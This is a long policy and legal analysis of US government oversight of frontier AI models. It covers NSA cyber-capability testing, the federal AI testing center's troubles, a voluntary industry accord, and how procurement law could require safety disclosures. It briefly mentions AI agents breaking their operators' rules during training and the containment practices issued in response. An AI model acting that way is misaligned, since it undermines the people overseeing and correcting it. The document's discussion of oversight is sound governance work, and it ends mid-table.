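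Section 3 gives the work to the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend civilian networks. They had 60 days to do two things:

1. Create a classified process for measuring how well AI models can carry out or support cyber operations. The NSA director decides which ones are advanced enough to be "covered frontier models."
2. Design a voluntary framework in which developers can ask whether a model is covered, give the government access to it, and help choose the "trusted partners" that will get it early to strengthen their defenses.

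The government may have access for "up to 30 days" before the developer plans to release the model to those partners. Because this is a maximum, a company that gave two days' access would be within the order's terms. The period ends when the partners get the model, which could be weeks before the public does. The order doesn't specify how the window applies to a company that releases a model directly to the public.

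Only hacking ability makes a model "covered." A model that was mediocre at hacking but could help someone make a pathogen would fall outside the framework, so the government would have to learn about that danger some other way, such as through the testing agreements.

The order says that nothing in Section 3 authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This gives developers limited protection, because it only stops officials from relying on Section 3 to require approval, and another provision preserves agencies' existing powers under other laws. The order also creates no rights companies could enforce in court. The directive against Anthropic came ten days after the order.

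The rejected draft would have allowed the government up to 90 days, and some industry officials had wanted 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR. Sean Cooksey, a BGR managing director and former counsel to Vice President JD Vance, called the shorter period a minor win for the industry. But he thought the two versions were substantially the same and that companies would still fear a voluntary system becoming mandatory.

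The order mentions NIST only as one of several bodies to consult, through the commerce secretary, and does not mention the center. *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times, says some officials thought the order had told a new group to do work the center was already doing. There is a reasonable case for the NSA's role, because its staff know how foreign governments attack networks and can use classified evidence. However, an intelligence agency is poorly placed to tell customers what it has found.

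### A framework the public cannot read

A White House official said the agencies finished the framework by the deadline at the start of August (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*). The administration did not say what was in it. On August 3, five Democratic senators asked for an unclassified account of how officials decide to restrict access to advanced models. They called the current approach "ad hoc and unpredictable" and warned that customers might turn to Chinese models if access to American ones could vanish without explanation. The senators also wanted Congress to put a framework into law, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight*.

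CBS News reported that the framework, which was still unpublished on September 10, does not require anyone to publish test results or say which companies took part. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company had submitted its newest flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, but there is no public record of what the testers found.

A lawsuit has not led to the framework's release either. The Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit, sued under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the administration in September. In early November, the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director declined to release key documents despite the agreement, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

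The government has good reason to keep the test questions secret, since developers could train their models on them and foreign agencies could learn what worries the NSA. But officials could publish how a company applies, how long a review takes and what happens after a bad result without revealing any tests. Smaller developers currently cannot find out what taking part would involve.

### The White House Accord

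The September 29 accord relies on the companies to check themselves. Six executives signed it with the president: Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Elon Musk, whose company xAI develops the Grok models. Under its commitments, as Indian Defense News describes them, each company should monitor what its frontier models can do, and whether they behave as intended, during training and after deployment. An internal team does the monitoring, outside assessors check it, and an independent committee of the board receives the audit reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

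The commitment to monitor models during training is valuable because the July attack on Hugging Face involved a model that OpenAI had not released. But the published accounts mention no requirement that companies show the audits to the government or the public. The accord is voluntary. The administration calls it "morally binding," so a company that ignored it would risk embarrassment and perhaps the president's anger. The administration has not said how it will monitor compliance, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*.

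| | Testing agreements | June 2 framework | White House Accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies known to take part | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI | OpenAI, by its own account | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI |
| Who tests | The center | NSA and other agencies | Company staff and outside assessors |
| Main dangers | Cyber, biological, chemical | Cyber | Cyber, biological, chemical, unauthorized access |
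| Timing | Before and after release | Up to 30 days before trusted partners get the model | During training and deployment |
| Who learns the results | The company and the center; sometimes the public | The government and, as appropriate, the developer | The company's board committee |

Meta signed the accord but is not among the companies with announced testing agreements, while Microsoft has an agreement but did not sign the accord. A developer that wanted no government testing could stay out of all three arrangements. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights and technology nonprofit, told the Associated Press that the mission of government evaluators becomes unclear if the largest companies are also building their own evaluation systems and hiring outsiders. Government evaluators could check the auditors, but the accord doesn't appear to give them that job.

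### Money, staff and directors

The center received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. The Associated Press puts this at about one-eighth of the British institute's budget. Transformer estimated in July that the British institute had almost six times the funding and more than three times the staff. The two comparisons imply a British budget of just under $60 million to about $80 million, a gap that is embarrassing for the United States, where most frontier developers are based.

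If an evaluator costs $300,000 a year in pay and overheads, a modest figure for this field, $10 million would support only about 33 people and leave nothing for computing. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told a House committee in July that testing experts could easily earn more in the private sector. He suggested bringing them into government temporarily.

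The center seems to be short of people more than talent. Transformer credits it with some of the strongest technical staff in Washington, including Paul Christiano, who previously led work on model alignment at OpenAI. Yet the system cards for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and for Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models list several vulnerabilities found by the British institute and none found by the American center. This suggests that the center finds fewer vulnerabilities, but companies choose what to include in system cards, so its evaluators may have reported problems that were left out.

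Frequent changes of leadership have added to the center's problems. The first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left in February 2025. In April 2026 the department hired Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, and the White House removed him after four days. Transformer attributes his removal partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, according to TechNews' *美商務部 AI 測試機構首長請辭，川普 AI 政策再添變數* (2026), which cited Reuters. When the Associated Press reported on the center in November, the head of NIST was also its acting director.

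### The halt in published assessments

In June, about a week after the president signed the executive order, officials including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross told the center to stop publishing model assessments while agencies carried out the order, according to unnamed sources in the Wall Street Journal report. The sources also said the White House had made the center take down its May announcement of new testing agreements. A White House spokeswoman replied that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda and working closely together. In August, members of Congress started asking about the missing reports.

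The halt was not complete. NIST's website lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released on June 16, after the reported instruction. The center also still publishes guidance. In October, it joined the NSA and CISA in issuing ten voluntary practices for handling incidents in which AI agents break their operators' rules during training or evaluation. ExecutiveGov reports that the practices include notifying the government and confirming that an agent is contained before it resumes work.

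The center seems to have stopped publishing findings about new American models. If so, the public can read the government's view of a Chinese competitor but not of the products most Americans use. Keeping an unfixed vulnerability secret makes sense while attackers could exploit it, but permanent silence about American models would be hard to justify on those grounds. It would also make the center's criticism of Chinese models less credible.

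### Reporting to the White House

The Associated Press reported on November 8 that officials at the center had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. It cited two unnamed former government officials who knew of the discussions. The White House did not answer specific questions about the center, but in a statement it pointed to the president's new Super Intelligence Force and a report on AI risks that he had commissioned from his science advisers.

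CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, a Reuters story from October 12, summarizes an article in The Information about a plan to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official said problems coordinating with the Commerce Department had shown that the center's leaders needed to be closer to decisions. A senior Commerce official said Lutnick himself had invited Kratsios and Cairncross six months earlier to help manage the center.

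This explanation is plausible because the center's experts had little influence on the decision to suspend Anthropic's models, and officials closer to the president's advisers might have more. The change could also bring funding, as some people argued to the Associated Press. Kratsios has told Congress that the center would benefit from more resources, and a request from the president's science adviser has influence in budget negotiations.

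But the center would also answer to Cairncross, who reportedly told it to stop publishing. Critics fear that officials could soften or suppress findings to please the technology industry. An administration in a dispute with one developer could also press evaluators to find fault with that developer's models, and the removal of Burns makes this a realistic worry. Informal reporting increases both risks because it leaves no clear record of who asked for a change in a finding. Putting the reporting line in writing and keeping the evaluators' original conclusions on file would give the White House the coordination it wants with much less harm to the center's independence.

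The arrangement may change again soon. According to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’*, the Super Intelligence Force, under Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton, has 120 days to make recommendations. That period ends around the beginning of February 2027, counting from the force's announcement in early October. The force's subjects include cybersecurity, biosecurity and how AI companies report breaches. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice told the Associated Press that Clayton's appointment fits a tendency to treat model safety as a national security matter that calls for secrecy, at the expense of consumer protection, privacy and civil rights.

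### Putting the center in law

A statute would prevent a commerce secretary acting alone from abolishing the center, and it could give the center duties that no official could suspend. Representative Jay Obernolte has worked on two versions of such a law. His bipartisan bill, H.R. 9363, would establish the center in law with $20 million a year, and the House science committee approved it unanimously in June. The June discussion draft that led to the FRONTIER Act would have authorized $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029.

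The draft would also have given the center a broader role. According to the summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, the center would have evaluated AI systems, received incident reports and licensed the private auditors of large developers, a job the FRONTIER Act gives to a new Under Secretary. The center could have charged those developers and auditors fees, and paid technical experts more than the normal federal salary scale allows.

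Obernolte still thinks the center will eventually need close to $100 million a year, and he told Kratsios so. He had offered an amendment to put that amount in H.R. 9363 but withdrew it because nobody could yet say exactly what the center would need. Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, said she would have voted for it. By the Associated Press's comparison, $20 million would bring the center to about a quarter of the British budget, and $100 million would exceed it.

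These amounts are only authorizations, so the center gets nothing until a separate appropriations law provides the money. H.R. 9363 will also lapse on January 3 unless it passes first. The Democrats who take over in January would probably be willing to revive it, given the bipartisan committee vote. The White House might even accept it, because funding an existing center imposes no duty on developers.

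### What a mandatory regime would require

Writing the center into law in its present form would secure its existence but give it no power over developers. To run a mandatory system, it would need a legal right to receive test results and access to models by a deadline before launch. A company that objected should be able to go to court.

NIST already has one power of this kind. Under the National Construction Safety Team Act of 2002, its teams can enter the site of a building collapse and subpoena evidence. They publish what they learn but can't fine anyone or rewrite building codes. Congress could copy this arrangement for AI and leave penalties to the attorney general or the Bureau of Industry and Security. This would answer the worry that developers will stop speaking frankly to the center if it becomes their regulator. Developers might still become more guarded, but they would no longer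 be free to withhold their models.

The center would need the staff and methods to meet its deadlines. Sayash Kapoor, an incoming professor at the University of California, Berkeley, told the Associated Press that there is still no standard process for testing how safely AI agents act. Older tests checked only the final result, such as whether an agent had booked the right flight, and could miss a serious mistake along the way. Reviewing every step takes much longer. The center would also need staff with security clearances, or a firm arrangement with the NSA for tests involving classified knowledge. Fees from developers could pay for some of this, if the amount did not depend on test results.

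Congress should separate testing from promotion. The center is now instructed both to encourage the adoption of American AI and to assess its dangers, so a damaging report about an American model would set back one of the center's own goals. The Atomic Energy Commission had a similar conflict over nuclear power, and in 1974 Congress abolished it and gave safety regulation to a new agency. The testing center is small enough that Congress could keep it and assign the promotional work to another part of the Commerce Department.

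The body's independence is the hardest thing to secure by law. Under the June draft, the commerce secretary would have appointed the director, which would not have protected Burns. The Supreme Court has become hostile to laws that limit the president's power to dismiss senior officials, so it might not uphold a fixed term. Congress requires a president to give advance notice and reasons before removing an inspector general, but in 2025 Trump dismissed more than a dozen without that notice.

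A duty to publish would be more reliable than job protection. The statute could require the center to publish a summary of each evaluation within, say, 30 days of a model's launch, explain every omission in writing, and give Congress a classified annex. An acting director would have the same duty as a permanent one, and the public could see when the center missed a deadline.

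## The legal authority for disclosure conditions in federal contracts

The Commerce Department's testing center cannot make a developer hand over a model, but an agency that buys AI can refuse to buy from a developer that withholds its safety tests. The government can set terms for its own purchases without having power over the whole AI industry, but each term needs a legal basis. That basis can be an act of Congress, a presidential order under the Procurement Act or an agency's own purchasing authority. It affects how much disclosure the government can require and how easily a court or a new administration can end the requirement.

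### How a condition becomes a clause

Most agencies buy under the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), a rulebook of standard clauses with instructions on when to use them. A council representing the White House procurement office, the Defense Department, the General Services Administration (GSA) and NASA writes the FAR. If Congress makes disclosure a condition of federal contracts, the council drafts the clause and contracting officers insert it in the contracts the statute covers. If the president orders the condition instead, the council and the agencies do the same work. An agency can also act alone by adding a clause to its own FAR supplement, such as the GSA's (the GSAR), if it has the statutory power and the clause does not contradict the FAR.

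Before a clause that imposes significant costs on contractors can take effect, 41 U.S.C. 1707 normally requires the government to publish the text in the Federal Register, accept comments for at least 30 days and wait at least 60 days after publication. The statute covers policies, procedures and forms as well as regulations, so an agency cannot avoid these steps by calling a new duty "guidance." In urgent and compelling circumstances, the government can issue a temporary rule first and take comments afterwards.

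A class deviation is faster than formal rulemaking because it lets an agency depart from the published regulations for a whole category of contracts. The GSA is using deviations to rewrite much of its supplement. Jeffrey Koses, in *GSA Acquisition Regulation (GSAR) Class Deviations in Response to Executive Order 14275* (2026), told the agency's buyers that changes would start as deviations and that formal rulemaking, with a full comment period, would follow. Each deviation lasts until the GSA rescinds it or writes it into the regulation, and the memo sets no deadline for either. New solicitations must use the new text from its effective date. A contracting officer who wants to add it to an existing contract must give the company something of value in return, so a disclosure clause would reach old contracts slowly.

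An agency probably cannot use a deviation to impose a major new duty without first taking comments. Section 1707 has no general exception for deviations, and a developer could argue that an expensive reporting clause is a procurement policy whatever the agency calls it. The GSA took the safer course in June 2026 and published its draft AI clause for comment.

Deviations are also easy to reverse, so a disclosure duty that rested on one could disappear quickly. The Defense Department, which now uses the name Department of War, issued *Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 40* (2026) to replace a June 29 version after a July 5 court order in Alibaba's favor and a July 13 decision to suspend the next phase of a cybersecurity certification program. Contracting officers had to remove or revise the certification requirements in new and existing contracts.

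Under 41 U.S.C. 1304, an agency generally cannot make contractors certify something unless a statute requires the certification or a senior official approves a written justification. An agency can avoid this restriction by asking for a company's test reports instead of a signed certificate that the company has tested properly. It loses little by doing so, because knowingly submitting a false report to the government is already a crime.

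### The Procurement Act and the nexus test

Congress passed the Procurement Act, formally the Federal Property and Administrative Services Act of 1949, in response to a commission led by former president Herbert Hoover that had found "shocking instances of wasteful practices" in government purchasing. The act created the General Services Administration (GSA) and put the president in charge of purchasing policy. Its stated purpose is to give the government an "economical and efficient system" for buying goods and services. Section 121(a) lets the president "prescribe policies and directives that the President considers necessary to carry out this subtitle."

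Courts disagree about what "carry out this subtitle" means. The Yale Journal on Regulation explains that presidents of both parties have read the phrase together with the act's purpose statement to claim power to do whatever makes purchasing more economical and efficient. Under a narrower reading, the president may only tell officials how to use powers that other sections of the act give them.

The leading case for the broad reading is *American Federation of Labor and Congress of Industrial Organizations v. Kahn* (1979). President Carter had set voluntary wage and price standards to fight inflation and ordered companies with contracts above $5 million to certify that they complied. The order would cover about $50 billion in purchasing. Labor unions sued, and the full federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld the order because the standards had a "sufficiently close nexus" to economy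 and efficiency. The court reasoned that lower prices across the economy would eventually lower the government's own costs, even if an agency sometimes had to reject the lowest bidder.

Chief Judge J. Skelly Wright wrote that economy and efficiency are broad terms that include the quality and suitability of what the government buys. But he stressed that the link to likely savings was important and that the decision did not give the president a "blank check." A judge who joined him wrote separately that the decision did not let a president go beyond the act's express provisions.

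The D.C. Circuit later relaxed the test it had applied in *Kahn*. In *UAW v. Chao* (2003), it upheld an order requiring contractors to post notices about employees' rights not to join a union, even though the order might have raised the government's costs. Although *Kahn* was cautious, an older Justice Department opinion concluded that every court to consider the question had found the president's authority broad. The Fourth Circuit, which covers Virginia and Maryland, was stricter. In *Liberty Mutual v. Friedman* (1981), it held that the government could not impose affirmative action duties on an insurer for selling workers' compensation policies to federal contractors, because the connection to procurement costs was too weak.

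### Vaccines and the minimum wage

President Biden's September 2021 order on COVID-19 tested the limits of the act. It led to a rule that contractors' employees must be vaccinated if they worked on a covered contract or shared a workplace with someone who did. The Sixth Circuit was the first appeals court to consider the rule. It ruled 2–1 against the government and worried that accepting the government's argument would leave no limit on the president's authority over contractors' employees, according to Federal News Network's *Appeals court deals another blow to contractor vaccine mandate*. The Fifth Circuit similarly feared "nearly unlimited authority to introduce requirements into federal contracts," ExecutiveGov reported.

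Judge Britt Grant gave the fullest account of the narrow reading in the Eleventh Circuit case, *State of Georgia v. President of the United States* (2022). She reasoned that a presidential directive is valid only if the officials who receive it already have the power to carry it out. Agencies can add restrictive conditions only where their own needs require it or another law allows it. They can specify how a product must perform, but nothing in the act let them set general health standards for contractors' employees. She also pointed out that Congress usually legislates explicitly when it wants to use contracts for social policy, as in the Clean Air Act, which bars contracts with companies that have criminally violated pollution standards.

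The Ninth Circuit disagreed in April 2023. It treated the vaccine rule as an exercise of "proprietary authority," the government's power as a customer, according to Mondaq's *9th Circuit Upholds President's Authority to Order Federal Contractor Vaccine Mandate*. Biden then rescinded his order, which left the court nothing to decide, so it vacated its opinion in *Mayes v. Biden* in December 2023.

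The courts divided again over Biden's $15 minimum wage for contractors' employees. The Tenth Circuit rejected a challenge by outdoor recreation businesses in *Bradford v. Department of Labor* (2024). Six months later, a divided Ninth Circuit panel sided with the challengers in *State of Nebraska v. Su* (2024). Judge Ryan Nelson held that the act's purpose statement does not itself give the president any power. He noted that Congress had written specific cost-saving rules into the act, such as requiring agencies that move offices to keep their furniture unless replacing it would be more economical. He reasoned that those rules would be pointless if the president could already order anything that saved money.

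His opinion also creates a problem for agencies that carry out presidential orders. The Labor Department had estimated that the wage rule would cost contractors $1.7 billion a year, but had not estimated the savings from higher productivity. The court held that the department had acted arbitrarily by failing to consider alternatives to the $15 wage, even though the president had chosen that wage. An agency writing a disclosure clause on the president's instructions should therefore explain why it rejected cheaper options, such as accepting system cards that companies already publish.

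In February 2025 the Fifth Circuit, which had rejected the vaccine rule two years earlier, upheld the same wage order in *Texas v. Trump* (2025). Bloomberg Government reported that Judge Irma Ramirez, writing for the court, relied on the act's "plain language" and said nearly all courts had recognized the breadth of the president's power. President Trump rescinded the wage order in March, and the Fifth Circuit's later order in *Texas v. Trump* (2025) vacated both her opinion and the lower court's judgment.

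| Appeals court and case | Condition | President's power | Status of the ruling |
|---|---|---|---|
| D.C. Circuit, *Kahn* (1979) | Wage and price standards | Upheld | Stands |
| Sixth, *Kentucky v. Biden* (2022, 2023) | Vaccination | Rejected | Appears to stand |
| Eleventh, *Georgia* (2022) | Vaccination | Rejected | Appears to stand |
| Fifth, *Louisiana v. Biden* (2022) | Vaccination | Rejected | Appears to stand |
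| Ninth, *Mayes* (2023) | Vaccination | Upheld | Vacated December 2023 |
| Tenth, *Bradford* (2024) | Minimum wage | Upheld | Stands; Supreme Court declined review in January 2025 |
| Ninth, *Nebraska* (2024) | Minimum wage | Rejected | Uncertain |
| Fifth, *Texas* (2025) | Minimum wage | Upheld | Vacated March 2025 |

The Ninth Circuit vacated *Mayes* and may have done the same to *Nebraska* after Trump rescinded the wage order, so *Nebraska* needs checking before anyone relies on it. A vacated opinion does not bind later judges in the Ninth Circuit, but they can still find it persuasive. Most of the vaccine rulings against the government were early decisions on whether it was likely to lose, and they do not bind courts elsewhere. The Supreme Court has not resolved the disagreement.

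A developer would therefore care a great deal about where it could sue. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are all based in California, within the Ninth Circuit, where *Mayes* is no longer binding and *Nebraska*, if it remains good law, favors the challenger. The government would rather defend a disclosure order in Washington, D.C. Even a successful challenge might protect only the company that brought it. In the Georgia case, the Eleventh Circuit agreed that the vaccine rule was probably unlawful but narrowed an injunction that had blocked it nationwide.

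The narrow reading fits the text better, but *A Fresh Look at the President's Procurement Power* (The Regulatory Review, 2024) warns that it would undermine the legal basis for countless settled rules for contractors. Judges may therefore hesitate to adopt it, which is another reason for a president to choose a disclosure condition that would survive either reading.

### Disclosure about one model or all of them

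Suppose the Department of Veterans Affairs wants to use a model from Calder AI, the fictional developer, to summarize patient records. A purchased-model clause would require Calder to give the department its test results, known risks and safeguards before installation and before each major update. An all-launches clause would require the same information about every model Calder released to anyone, including a video generator the department would never use.

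The purchased-model clause is easy to defend. *Kahn* treats quality and suitability as part of economy and efficiency, and the department cannot judge either without knowing how often the model produces a made-up diagnosis. The clause is also easy to defend under the narrow reading, because buyers may set minimum performance standards and conditions that meet their needs. The department could probably write this clause without a presidential order.

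However, a buyer's needs may not cover every danger that matters to the public. The department has an obvious interest in whether an outsider could hijack the model and whether the model ignores instructions. An office that summarizes medical records would find it harder than a defense laboratory to justify asking how well the model could help design a pathogen. An agency could strengthen its case by describing how its own staff might misuse the model, but it should not simply copy a list of catastrophic risks from a bill.

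*Kahn* is the government's best precedent for the all-launches clause, because Carter's standards covered a company's prices generally, not just what it charged the government. Officials could argue that agencies will buy Calder's later models, and that a company careless with one model may be careless with the next. This argument might succeed in the D.C. Circuit, although the expected benefits, better information and less risk, are harder to measure than savings.

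The all-launches clause would probably fail under the narrow reading. The department does not need tests of a video generator it is not buying, and no section of the act gives it general oversight of AI companies. A bidder could also raise a standard objection to unnecessary requirements, that the clause is "unduly restrictive of competition," because it would exclude companies whose products meet the department's needs.

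The clause would also look like an attempt to bypass Congress, which is still considering bills that would require much the same reports. President Obama faced that objection over a 2011 draft order that would have made contractors disclose certain political spending. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Presidential Authority to Impose Requirements on Federal Contractors* (2011), the draft resembled a bill that the previous Congress had considered but not passed. Obama never issued the order, and Congress later barred agencies from demanding such disclosures from bidders. Congress could respond to an AI order the same way.

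Requiring public disclosure raises a further legal problem, even for a model the government is buying. In *Chrysler v. Brown* (1979), Chrysler tried to stop the government from releasing reports the company had filed about its employment of women and minorities. The Supreme Court found that Congress was "not concerned with public disclosure of trade secrets or confidential business information" when it passed the laws the government cited, including the Procurement Act. Judge Grant complained that lower courts had paid this case little attention. The decision is a serious obstacle to an order requiring a developer to publish confidential test results, though it does not prevent an agency from reading them.

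A carefully written disclosure clause can go somewhat beyond the purchased product to cover other things that affect the service the agency is paying for. For example, it could require disclosure of a security breach at the company that holds the agency's data, an incident involving the same model at another customer, and tests of a new version that will automatically replace the old one. An agency could also leave disclosure optional and give bidders credit for good safety evidence. It would have to list this factor in the solicitation, because the law requires it to choose a winner using only the factors listed there.

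### Unconstitutional conditions

Even a clause with clear statutory authority must comply with the First Amendment. No company has a right to a federal contract, and the court in *Kahn* reasoned that businesses that dislike the government's terms can decline them. But under the unconstitutional conditions doctrine, the government may not use a benefit to make people give up a constitutional right, even if it could refuse them the benefit.

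In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society* (2013), the Supreme Court ruled 6–2 that Congress could not make organizations adopt a policy explicitly opposing prostitution as a condition of receiving money to fight HIV/AIDS abroad. Several organizations had objected that the policy would alienate governments and make it harder to work with prostitutes. The Court said the government may decide what its money pays for, but may not "leverage funding to regulate speech outside the contours of the program itself." It struck down the requirement because it made recipients adopt the government's opinion as their own, including in work they paid for themselves.

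The case involved grants, but contractors have First Amendment rights too. In *Board of County Commissioners v. Umbehr* (1996), the Court held that a county could not end a trash hauler's contract in retaliation for his criticism of its officials. A court would probably apply the same distinction to an AI contract. Test results for the model Calder is selling concern the government's own purchase, while a report on the video generator is speech about a product outside the contract.

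A company-wide clause can still be constitutional. In *Rumsfeld v. FAIR* (2006), the Court said the government may attach a condition to funding if it could constitutionally impose the same requirement directly. If Congress could order all developers to report a benchmark score, it could require the same of contractors. The all-launches clause is therefore most vulnerable where it demands an opinion, such as how likely the company thinks its models are to cause a disaster. Requiring developers to endorse the government's view of AI risk would come closest to the policy the Court struck down in 2013.

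The First Amendment's limits on compelled speech apply to Congress as well as the president. Congress can authorize disclosure conditions that the Procurement Act does not, but a new statute would not make it constitutional to compel contractors to express an opinion.

### The preference for commercial terms

Agencies buy most AI as a commercial product, which limits the conditions they can add. Congress passed the Federal Acquisition Streamlining Act of 1994 to let the government buy such products on terms close to those private customers get. As far as practicable, contracts for these products should contain only clauses that implement laws or executive orders, or that match standard commercial practice. A disclosure clause is therefore allowed if it implements a requirement from Congress or the president. An agency acting alone must usually show that its clause resembles the terms private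 customers get.

A request for a system card should qualify as a normal commercial term, since large developers already publish system cards. Access to internal safety records is not a normal commercial term, and neither is a right to delay an update until officials have read a report. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement's *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) raises a related objection to the GSA draft, which is that many contractors only resell or build on another company's model and cannot make the developer change its standard terms or reveal proprietary information.

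The coalition represents government suppliers and wants lighter duties, but it is right about the reseller's position. A contract clause could let the developer report directly to the agency, so that the reseller never sees the confidential material. If the developer refused, the agency could choose another model. Punishing the reseller would accomplish little, because it never had the information.

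The commercial preference may be difficult to enforce in court. Percipient.ai, an AI company, argued that the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency had ignored the defense version of the preference (10 U.S.C. 3453) when it chose to develop software instead of considering Percipient's product. A panel of the Federal Circuit let the company sue, but the full court overturned that decision in August 2025 and limited such claims to actual or prospective bidders on the contract. The Supreme Court then declined to hear the case, according to Jenner & Block's *Supreme Court Declines Review in Percipient.ai*. A developer that sells only through a reseller may therefore be unable to protest a disclosure clause on this ground, although the reseller could.

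### Conditions enacted by Congress

Congress can avoid the dispute over the Procurement Act by putting the disclosure condition in a statute. The most useful precedent is section 889 of the defense authorization act for fiscal 2019, which targets telecommunications equipment from Huawei, ZTE and certain other Chinese companies. It bars agencies from buying the equipment and from contracting with any company that uses it as a substantial or essential part of any system, even in work unrelated to the government. A president would struggle to defend such a company-wide condition under the Procurement Act alone.

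Section 889 also shows how agencies carry out a statute through contract paperwork. Under the Defense Department's 2026 deviation, which combines section 889 with an earlier ban, bidders must state whether they supply the covered equipment. A bidder that answers yes must give details, and the contracting officer cannot award the contract unless the office that needs the product reports that a waiver exists. Contractors must also report covered equipment they discover later. These provisions apply to commercial products. A disclosure law could use the same sequence by requiring a company to state which frontier models it offers, submit a confidential file on each, and report new ones before launch.

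Huawei challenged section 889 as an unconstitutional punishment, and a federal court in Texas rejected the claim in 2020. The ruling supports Congress's power to choose the government's suppliers, but it does not settle whether an AI disclosure law would be constitutional. Section 889 requires contractors to disclose facts about equipment only to the government, so it raises few of the free-speech problems that a duty to publish opinions would.

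The defense act for fiscal 2026, signed in December 2025, comes closer to AI safety. Section 1513 directs the Defense Department to develop a security framework for the AI it acquires and to add requirements for contractors to its purchasing rules. The framework is meant to address threats such as tampering with training data and theft of models. Section 1532 bars AI made by the Chinese company DeepSeek and certain other companies from defense systems and contract work. Both provisions concern AI that the department buys or that contractors use to serve it, and neither requires a developer to report the dangerous capabilities of every new model before launch.

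To create such a duty, Congress should specify the models covered, the deadline and who sees the information, and state that the duty applies to commercial products. Under 41 U.S.C. 1906, a new procurement law generally does not apply to commercial purchases unless it explicitly covers them, it carries penalties, or the FAR Council determines that exempting them would harm the government. Without an explicit statement, a clause for frontier AI might not apply when agencies buy it through ordinary commercial subscriptions.

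Congress nearly always passes an annual defense bill, and vetoing it is politically damaging for a president, so the bill is an attractive place for a disclosure condition. Trump vetoed the fiscal 2021 bill, and Congress overrode him. The fiscal 2027 bill appears to be unfinished in early December 2026, and there is no sign that it will require disclosure of safety information before launch. The final text could still contain narrower AI reporting terms for defense suppliers, so anyone relying on the act will need to check the agreed version when Congress publishes it.

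## What federal contracts now require AI vendors to disclose

Federal agencies already put some disclosure conditions in their AI contracts without waiting for Congress. The most detailed conditions come from the General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that other agencies can use. Its new clause covers large language models (LLMs), the models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The clause is mainly meant to protect government data, and only a few of its provisions concern safety.

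### The policy behind the clause

The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) tells agencies what to ask of AI vendors in two memoranda. M-25-22, from April 2025, mostly covers purchasing practices. It tells agencies to keep control of their data, avoid depending on a single supplier and have vendors warn them before adding new AI features to a service. Mondaq's *GSA Delays Rollout Of AI Procurement Terms And Conditions* (2026) describes the GSA clause as a way to carry out that memo.

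M-26-04, from December 2025, carries out *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, an executive order President Trump signed that July. The order lets agencies buy only LLMs that follow two "unbiased AI principles." The first requires a model to answer truthfully and admit uncertainty. The second requires it to be politically neutral, so its developer may not deliberately build partisan judgments into its answers unless users ask for them or can easily see them. A vendor can show that it meets the second principle by disclosing documents such as test results or the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a user types anything.

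M-26-04 tells agencies to obtain at least four things when they buy an LLM:

- the vendor's acceptable use policy;
- a model card, system card or data card, summarizing the model's training, risks, safeguards and benchmark scores;
- guides or other help for users;
- a way for users to report bad answers.

Agencies may ask for more if they need it, including the system prompt, bias test results and any changes another company has made to the model.

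The card is the only document on the minimum list likely to mention dangerous capabilities, and the developer largely decides what goes in it. A company that already publishes system cards could send the agency a link. The optional documents could reveal much more, but most of them concern accuracy and bias. A vendor might therefore have to explain how it tests a model for political slant, but not how it tests whether the model would help someone make biological weapons.

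### When the GSA clause applies

The GSA issued the clause, GSAR 552.239-7001, as a class deviation on September 28, 2026, and has required it in new GSA solicitations since October 19. According to Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026), the clause applies if the government is buying a system in which an LLM is a "material feature" and government data goes directly into the model or comes out of it.

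The clause does not apply if the contractor uses an LLM only for its own office work, or if the LLM is incidental to the product. For example, an engineering firm that drafts internal memos with a chatbot would be exempt, but not a firm that sells an agency a chatbot. The contracting officer, the official who manages the contract, can specify otherwise. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, notes that the clause expressly covers document and productivity tools with AI features.

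The clause has no threshold for computing power or revenue, so it covers small language models as well as frontier models. It does not cover other kinds of AI, so a biology model that designs proteins could fall outside the clause even if it were more dangerous than most chatbots.

Contracting officers may add the clause to existing contracts. The GSA's schedule contracts work like a catalog of products at agreed prices, and the agency changes many of them at once through a "refresh." The law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* reports that the GSA planned to include the clause in a refresh on November 6, but it is unclear whether that refresh went out on time. In an earlier round, National Law Review's *The GSA AI Clause Clock Is About to Start* (2026) warned that contractors would have 60 days to accept such a change and could lose their contracts if they refused.

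### What contractors must report

Most of the deadlines below come from Legal 500's *GSA's New AI Contracting Clause* (2026). The seven-day rule comes from the text that Will quotes.

| Event | When the contractor must tell the government |
|---|---|
| Adding or replacing a model | 30 days before |
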